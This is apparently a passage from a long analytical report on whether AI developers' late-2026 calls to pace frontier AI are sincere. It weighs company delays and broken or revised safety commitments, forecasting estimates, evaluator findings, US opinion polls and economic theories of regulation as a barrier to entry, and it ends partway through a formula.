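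Anthropic also reassigned staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees, most of them from teams that train and run the models, had already moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders. Experienced researchers are scarce, so moving them may be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay. It is also harder to fake than a postponed release date, because so many employees would know. But some of the work also benefits the company commercially. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which helps prevent the theft of a dangerous model and also protects the company's most valuable property.

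Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt from the wait, which Amodei calls an experiment.

Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the same development that Amodei gave as a reason to slow down. Google broke no promise, since Hassabis had backed Amodei's proposal without committing his company to any delay.

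Musk's endorsement did not commit xAI to anything either. Support for pacing did not reliably predict what a company did that autumn. Google, whose AI chief supported pacing, kept releasing models. Zuckerberg argued against it, but the delay he reports at Meta is longer than Anthropic's, although Meta delayed a release (Muse) and Anthropic delayed a training run.

### How much time the six-week delay buys

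The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan borrowed, modelled Anthropic's measures within a day of the announcement. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length.

The figure comes from a simulation using the group's model of AI progress, in which AI gradually takes over the research that improves it. A user can add a policy to the model and see how much later certain milestones arrive. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the model gives a wide range of possible delays, and the median is the middle of that range. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six weeks.

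The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest a further reason in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which discusses a different plan, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist. Post-training is the more specialised training that developers use to improve a model after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into an AI that does AI research better than people. If so, starting the next pretraining run late changes little.

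The group's estimates for other measures help to show the scale. They refer to different milestones, so the comparison is only rough.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research, kept up as AI research speeds up | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
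| A 60 to 90-day wait of the same kind, from January 2027 | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |
| A 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The period of explosive self-improvement arrives about a year later |

A 14-day wait can slow progress more than a six-week pretraining delay because it recurs: each new model has to wait before it can speed up work on the next. The pretraining delay happens only once, and researchers can work around it. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic continues what is so far only an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. The last row comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They think even a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

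The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so a finding that voluntary measures achieve little helps its case. But Lifland called Anthropic's 14-day wait non-negligible and useful as practice. The figure of 2 to 3 days covers only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. It leaves out whatever the extra security and alignment work achieves in the meantime, which was Amodei's stated purpose.

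Amodei described six weeks as very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was talking about the delay's effect on Anthropic, while Lifland was talking about its benefit to the world. A delay can set the company back and still be nearly useless to everyone else, but the two effects are connected. If research continues almost as before, Anthropic loses less of its technical lead than the six weeks suggest, and mostly gives up six weeks of sales of the next model. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of that time, even before allowing for the research that continues during the delay.

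### The release calendar and the stock market listing

Anthropic released new models and went public while it was calling for restraint. The first pacing essay appeared on 12 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News describes as the largest initial public offering in history. The second essay appeared on 30 November.

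Tech Trenches sees a pattern in these dates and similar ones from earlier years, with each warning close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. But from 12 September to 30 November, Anthropic had two product launches, published its prospectus and listed its shares. About four-fifths of the days in that period fall within ten days of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked suspicious too.

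The blog has a better argument about which products Anthropic delayed. Anthropic released the models it could sell that quarter on schedule and postponed a training run that no customer was waiting for, so the delay is limited evidence of its willingness to lose money. The pause on general releases is a more direct commercial sacrifice, although it began after the two November models were out. But a company worried mainly about its next generation of models would also delay that generation and keep selling the current one.

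The listing doesn't contradict anything Amodei has said, because pacing means slower progress and he has never proposed that Anthropic stop growing. The company disclosed the delay to the people buying its shares, in a prospectus that also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Shareholders will now be able to react to each delay, which will make Anthropic's future decisions more informative than those it made as a private company.

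Outsiders would learn more from how the companies divide their computing power than from the timing of what they say and do. A company that devoted most of it to making models more capable and very little to safety would have trouble claiming that safety came first, whatever its chief executive wrote. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. Their sample disclosure, which is hypothetical, gives 64 per cent to capabilities research and 4 per cent to all other research.

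### Promises changed or missed

In July 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI has acquired far more computing power since, so that amount would be a much smaller share of its present supply. The team working on the problem seems never to have received the promised share, though OpenAI never published figures that would settle the matter. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get the computing power they needed.

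OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for safety work is the most damaging in the record, because the commitment was specific and expensive and concerned a danger that OpenAI had described as existential. It shows that OpenAI put other work ahead of safety when it allocated resources. It can't show that nobody at OpenAI meant the warning, because Leike and his colleagues had asked for the computing power and resigned partly over such issues.

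Anthropic's promises were more detailed. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level. In the original version, the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not defined ASL-4 as promised. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 policy, and that the current version did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current version lacked the detailed tests for early warning signs that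 the 2023 policy had promised. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention that the company had dropped this commitment, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

This change was modest in substance. Anthropic also made it before the promise fell due, so it broke no policy then in force. That is hardly reassuring, because a company can avoid ever breaking a commitment if it can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

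The commitment to pause lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it in the third version of the policy. Time reported that the company would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. A sincere company could accept this argument, which treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. But the new policy removed the promise just as models were becoming capable enough for it to matter. In June, Tech Trenches made a similar objection to an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, describing it as one that "never has to be kept".

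Nine months after dropping its unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, because its security and alignment fell short of the standard it wanted. It had originally promised to pause in a similar situation. The written policy was a poor predictor of Anthropic's conduct both before and after the promise was dropped.

OpenAI also made its safety rules depend on those of its competitors. In 2025 it wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours paraphrases this as a warning that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. The paraphrase leaves out OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the overall danger would not rise meaningfully,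 though it would judge for itself whether each condition was met.

The remaining companies promised less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI, Meta and Google joined other developers in promising to publish rules for handling severe risks. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six. Meta published its rules the same February and said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. Google had separately promised the White House that it would report on the safety of significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety information about three weeks later, on the grounds that the first release had been experimental.

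The table takes one promise from each company.

| Company | Promise | Cost of keeping it | Kept? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Postpone pretraining of the next model from November to January | Up to six weeks of sales, and part of a lead of a few months | Still running | Nobody has confirmed either date |
| OpenAI | Give 20 per cent of the computing power secured by July 2023 to alignment | Computing power that could have gone to products | No, according to people familiar with the team | None; the evidence came from staff and journalists |
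| Google DeepMind | Report on the safety of significant new models | Staff time and some disclosure | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anyone could see that the report was missing |
| Meta | Stop developing a model whose critical risks it can't reduce | Possibly the whole model | Unknown | Meta judges its own models |
| xAI | Publish final safety rules within three months | Little | Three months late | Anyone could see that the rules were missing |

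Anyone can check whether a company has kept the less demanding promises in this table, because they involve publishing a document. Checking the more demanding ones requires information that only the company has.

### Scores and outside checks

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on commitments they made to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023, about matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave companies credit for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took the next five places, with at least 60 per cent each. xAI had not signed, so it has no score.

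The results on security show how hard these scores are to interpret. Companies averaged only 17 per cent on protecting their models' trained parameters, or weights, from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had poor security, while others may have had good security and sensibly declined to describe it in public. The scorers could not tell which, because the White House had created no way to monitor what the companies did. Much of the wording of the original commitments was also so vague that the scorers had to decide what would count as compliance.

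OpenAI could rank first on the White House commitments despite failing to provide the computing power it had promised, because that promise was not among them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company received better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. Meta's low grade is compatible with its score of at least 60 per cent for the White House commitments, because a company can keep modest promises and still do much less than experts think the danger requires. The reviewers relied on published material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they could not inspect unreleased models or see how a company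 divided its computing power.

Someone working inside the company could see more, which is why Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. These findings give outside support to one of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR considered the evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

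Mowshowitz calls the commitment to admit evaluators excellent but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully honoured it. In his view, even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect and finds admitting evaluators expensive and annoying. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for real use. He worries that any company could learn to write reports that meet a legal requirement and reveal little.

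No evaluator has publicly confirmed Anthropic's latest measures. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a log of which research jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides which work is exempt as safety research. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay was a natural gap between projects, with the computing power going to post-training instead. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. The risk of whistleblowing is a real deterrent. In 2024 the public learned about OpenAI's missing computing power mainly from departing staff and unnamed insiders, though they spoke only after the damage was done. Amodei himself wrote in the second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies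 as a complete solution".

### From conduct to motive

The record is enough to show that the companies do more than talk but do not consistently put safety first. OpenAI cancelled a launch, and Anthropic moved well over a hundred people away from making its models more capable or toward making them safer. But OpenAI also released a model that its testers could not vouch for, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

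Motive is harder to establish because different motives can produce the same conduct. An executive who believed that AI was safer in his own company's hands than in a rival's would keep his company near the front of AI development and ask everyone to slow down together, but an executive interested only in profit might do the same. No document can show whether Amodei really holds that belief.

Some observers judge the people instead. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". This is an informed impression from before the stock market listing. The same article quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that the worry among Anthropic's employees is real but thinks it makes matters worse. He argues that when worried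 people are willing to build AI, their example makes it acceptable for anybody to build it.

Anthropic may provide better evidence in January, when safety and profit could clearly conflict. It has said it will extend the delay if its security and alignment are still not good enough, and by then its competitors may have released stronger models. An extension would be expensive, especially for a company with new shareholders. If training begins on time, outsiders will need to know what standard Anthropic had set and whether an evaluator agreed the company had met it.

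## Surveys and experiments: what the public believes about AI companies

In autumn 2026, most Americans distrusted the people who run AI companies, and most also believed that AI could be as dangerous as those people said. Pollsters have hardly measured whether Americans think the companies issue these warnings for their own benefit, though that matters more to the sincerity claim.

### Distrust and fear together

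Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies; 45 per cent said they did not trust them at all and 29 per cent said not so much. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

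If 74 per cent distrust the leaders and 73 per cent fear for human survival, at least 47 per cent must do both, because the two figures add up to 147 per cent. The true figure is very probably a majority, since it could be under half only if people who distrust the leaders were much less worried about AI than everyone else. At most a quarter of Americans could believe both that the leaders are untrustworthy and that the danger is a fiction, because only 25 per cent were unconcerned about human survival.

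The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Anyone with that worry almost certainly thinks both that serious harm is possible and that the companies are falling short. The poll surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days to 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. Most respondents (69 per cent) said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A slowdown would be a good thing according to 55 per cent of respondents, while 13 per cent thought it would be a bad one.

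CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also doubted that the companies would manage the technology by themselves, and wanted development to slow down but not stop.

Distrust doesn't seem to stop people from supporting the kind of rule the companies say they want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. At least 60 per cent of Americans must therefore both distrust the leaders and support the standards. Many of them presumably want independent standards because they distrust the leaders. But the only drawback mentioned in the question was slower development,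 not that small firms might struggle to comply, so the answers can't show what people would think of a rule that protected the largest companies.

Some of the public's distrust of AI executives probably comes from a wider distrust of powerful institutions, and would exist whatever the executives said about extinction. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* summarises a Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it.

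The public does not clearly favour executives who warn more about AI. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings (favourable minus unfavourable opinions) from a survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May. Amodei scored −33, above Altman (−51) and Zuckerberg (−66) but well below Microsoft's Satya Nadella (−3), who is much less known for talking about catastrophe. Companies that sell familiar products, such as phones and office software, generally did better. Asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 per cent of voters chose none or weren't sure. Veleonis advises business leaders on public opinion, so it benefits from finding that they have a problem with the public, but its findings agree with Quinnipiac's.

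The companies' warnings have not done much to make the public trust them. This is only slight evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing, since marketing often fails and the intended audience may be investors or corporate customers.

### Opinion before the September warnings

Public concern about AI began well before Amodei's September essay. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of the Republicans surveyed. In May, 71 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report 64 per cent for a similar question in a poll that the Associated Press and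 the research organisation NORC published on 8 October. The two pollsters used different methods, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that concern fell, but there is no sign of a surge.

When pollsters repeated a question, the answers changed little. In September, 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a rise small enough to be chance. Both questions concern AI's effects in general, so fear of extinction may have grown more. Still, much of the public already wanted regulation, which counts against the view that the companies frightened people into wanting it.

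### Whether people think the warnings are self-serving

People who distrust an AI company may hold almost any opinion about its warnings. One person may distrust Anthropic because it is building something dangerous, another because they think it has made the danger up, and a third because they consider it incompetent, though honest in its warning. All three would give Quinnipiac the same answer. The question YouGov put to Americans on 13 November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), has the same limitation.

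One poll did ask about motive. YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online between 2 and 6 September 2023 for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates limits on AI. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 68 per cent believed that companies advocating strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the general public, while 31 per cent believed they were acting out of self-interest. The margin of error was 3.2 points, too small for chance to explain the majority.

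But the result is weaker than it looks. The institute's announcement paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, and small changes of wording could matter. "Companies advocating for strict safety controls" sounds like a description of responsible firms, and a respondent who didn't know that some of these firms were also building the most powerful models might well have thought of other companies. The two answers add up to 99 per cent, although 30 per cent of respondents in the same poll took neither side on whether powerful models should be open to everyone. This suggests that people could not easily say they were unsure. Respondents also had to choose between public spirit and self-interest, although a company can have both motives.

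Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports on a survey conducted six weeks earlier by the same think tank and pollster, in which 82 per cent of 1,001 people surveyed between 18 and 21 July 2023 did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. This distrust is little guide to what people think of companies' motives. If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least half would have thought both that companies asking for strict controls meant well and that executives should not be left to regulate AI. These views are compatible, just as people routinely want inspections of restaurants whose cooks they believe to be honest.

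No pollster seems to have repeated the motive question in 2026. The closest result is from Dima (2026), who says in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, an article about a Politico poll in six Western countries, that the public regards researchers' warnings as genuine. We can't infer from this what the public thinks of companies' warnings. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue his warning, whereas Anthropic issued its own while preparing to sell shares, so people may reasonably judge the two differently.

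The 2023 result is also too old to show what people think now. YouGov ran the poll only four months after Altman called for a licensing agency, and two years before Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. A new poll would be more useful if it asked separately whether executives believe their warnings and whether the rules they propose would help their companies against competitors, since many people might answer yes to both.

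Even a well-designed poll would only measure the companies' reputation. Respondents have not seen Anthropic's internal messages or sat in its board meetings, so they judge from news reports and their views of business in general. Whether 68 per cent believe that a company means well or that it is lying, the result adds nothing to the evidence from its conduct.

### How the questions shape the answers

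Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what else people can choose. In the American results of the Politico survey, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), nearly half chose pausing over continuing. The survey questioned 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and most people who wanted restraint chose that over a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found much higher support for an immediate pause that would last until developers had proved AI safe.

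| Poll | What people could choose or were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026, American results | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
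| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proved safe | Just under two-thirds in support |

The surveys suggest that a majority of Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but that support for a complete stop is less firm. An advocate of a moratorium could say that nearly two-thirds of Americans want one, while an opponent could put the figure at only 30 per cent.

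The Future of Life Institute and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute both want tighter limits on AI. A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing which questions to ask and which results to announce, even if a reputable firm does the interviewing. But sponsorship can't explain the widespread worry and support for regulation, because universities and news organisations that don't campaign for tighter limits found them too. Sponsorship is a more serious problem for the question about companies' motives, where the only result comes from an advocacy group.

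Most of these polls covered only the United States. Politico's also covered Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and Dima reports that in all six countries more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Between 45 and 51 per cent in each country favoured a pause. So the fear extends to other rich Western countries, but these results don't show whether people there distrust AI companies as much as Americans do.

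### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics such as Sarah Shoker say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

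Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about existential threats, a second read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment used all three measures.

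The stories about existential threats made people more worried about those threats. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, although they should have fallen if the stories were a distraction from those harms. Perhaps they rose because one alarming story about AI made people readier to believe others. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and might have been due to chance. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

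The second experiment produced one finding that fits the charge. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Because a few of that many tests will look significant by luck, they applied a stricter standard, which this finding narrowly missed. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, so luck is the more likely explanation, though a small effect remains possible.

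The autumn polls give some idea of how people respond to months of news about rogue AI agents, rather than to five headlines read once, although they can't show whether the news caused the answers. In the October AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. After a month of warnings about machines escaping control, people evidently still worried about jobs and about what other people might do with AI.

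This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the warnings distract the public. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a legislature has limited time, while a person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question. To answer it, researchers would need to compare what legislatures and regulators worked on before and after the warnings became prominent.

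## Theory: how compliance costs can keep new firms out

The argument that compliance costs keep new firms out starts from David Sacks's objection about fixed costs. If a rule makes every AI company spend $2 million a year on safety reports and auditors, the cost is 0.02 per cent of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year and 20 per cent for one that sells $10 million. Some small companies therefore close and others never start, so the survivors face less competition and can charge more.

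All of this is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the survivors come out ahead, because they have to pay for the rule too.

### A market with room for five firms

Economists often use a free-entry model, in which firms keep entering a market until the next one could not cover its costs. Suppose n identical firms each decide how much to produce. The customer who values the product most will pay 60 more than a unit costs to produce, and the price falls by 1 with every unit sold. Each firm then sells 60/(n + 1) units at a price 60/(n + 1) above the unit cost, so its gross profit, before fixed costs, is 3600/(n + 1)².

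With five firms, each makes a gross profit of 3600/36, or 100. If the fixed cost of being in business is also 100, all five break even. A sixth firm would cut everyone's gross profit to about 73, which is less than the fixed cost, so it stays out. The table shows what happens when a regulation raises the fixed cost for every firm, assuming a firm that breaks even stays in business.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that fit | Gross profit per firm | Net profit per firm | Price above unit cost |
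|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 4 | 144 | 34 | 12 |
| 144 | 4 | 144 | 0 | 12 |
| 400 | 2 | 400 | 0 | 20 |

The popular version of the argument leaves out net profit. When the fixed cost rises to 144, one firm leaves the market and customers pay more, but the four remaining firms still make no net profit because they spend all their extra revenue on compliance. At 400, only two firms remain and they make no net profit either, so an incumbent would have gained nothing by lobbying for either rule.

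At 110, however, each survivor earns 34. The rule costs a survivor 10, but it also removes a rival, which is worth 44. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that this result does not depend on these exact numbers. If there is room for five firms but not six, each of the five earns at most 27, the difference between gross profits of 100 with five firms and 73 with six. If the fixed cost then rises to just over 100, the four survivors earn almost 44 each. The same reasoning works in most standard models of competition between a few firms, because losing a rival is worth more when there are fewer of them.

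A firm can gain from a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals. Suppose a rule raises the largest firm's fixed cost from 100 to 140 and everyone else's from 100 to 110. The others can't all cover 110, so one leaves. The largest firm then earns 144 before fixed costs, which leaves a profit of 4, where it used to break even. A company's support for rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals is therefore weaker evidence that it is sincere. Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a firm may appear to argue against its own interests because it expects competitors to leave the market.

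The result depends on a rival leaving first. If the firm that lobbied for the rule leaves first, it has paid to help its rivals. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals will expect that firm to stay, because nobody would pay to raise an industry's costs and then quit. This seems reasonable for a rich AI developer, but several of its rivals are also rich and may be just as determined to stay. The gain also shrinks as the rule becomes more expensive, until another firm leaves.

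An incumbent can be much surer of gaining from the rule if it avoids the compliance cost. Suppose four firms are already in the market, and the rule adds 44 to a newcomer's costs but nothing to theirs. A fifth firm would bring in 100 against costs of 144, so it stays out, and the four each make a profit of 44. If they had to pay the 44 too, they would make no profit. Incumbents might avoid the cost because the law exempts products already on sale, or because they already do what it requires. A developer that tests its models for its own reasons pays little more when testing becomes compulsory. Having already paid to comply can also help an incumbent, because it can't recover that money by leaving the market, while a newcomer can still decide not to spend it.

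The size of the existing fixed cost matters at least as much. Adding 10 to a fixed cost of 100 reduces the number of firms from five to four. If the fixed cost is only 1, the same market has room for 59 firms, and adding 10 reduces that to 17. Training a frontier model already costs so much that an audit may hardly affect who can do it. The same audit could ruin companies that make small custom models, the ones Sacks says he is worried about. His objection is therefore strongest against a rule designed for frontier developers that also applies to firms far behind them.

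### Why an industry might want regulation

The classic account comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. In his view, an industry with political influence would ask for restrictions rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry as the quotas, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer to refining.

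Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept out new trunk airlines. He also cited an estimate that the federal deposit insurer's power over new banks had reduced their rate of entry by 60 per cent. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell even though more than 5,000 firms a year applied for federal certificates and the freight that licensed carriers hauled grew enormously.

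Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. If the limits reflected economic interests, they should have been looser where many farmers owned trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, since trucks competed less for long-distance business. Stigler found both patterns, but limits were also looser where roads were good, which may simply be because good roads can bear heavier trucks. Together, the three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways more openly. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

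In Stigler's best examples, an official could refuse a newcomer permission to do business. An audit is a weaker barrier, because a newcomer that pays for it can still enter the market. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 resembles the Civil Aeronautics Board more than most of the companies' later proposals do.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how such rules win public support. Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. The title refers to two groups that favor laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, are glad to have less competition that day.

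Yandle also thought regulators had reason to prefer simple, uniform rules, because these are easy to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Uniform rules are also the most likely to cost a small firm as much as a large one, so they can create a harmful barrier even if nobody intended it.

This theory fits the AI debate better than the charge of insincerity does, because it assumes that the Baptists mean what they say. It also allows an AI company to be both Baptist and bootlegger, with safety researchers who fear a catastrophe and a finance department that would welcome fewer competitors. But it can't settle whether a particular rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about the harm. Yandle later called his idea "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) calls the pattern universal, and if every regulation has bootleggers,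 finding some behind an AI bill tells us little about that bill.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm profits from raising its rivals' costs. They considered a dominant firm competing with many small ones. A firm that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money at first and may never earn it back, but one that raises their costs can profit immediately. The rivals don't have to close, because higher costs lead them to produce less, which raises the price. Regulation is one way to raise rivals' costs, along with exclusive contracts and expensive advertising races.

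If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs)]

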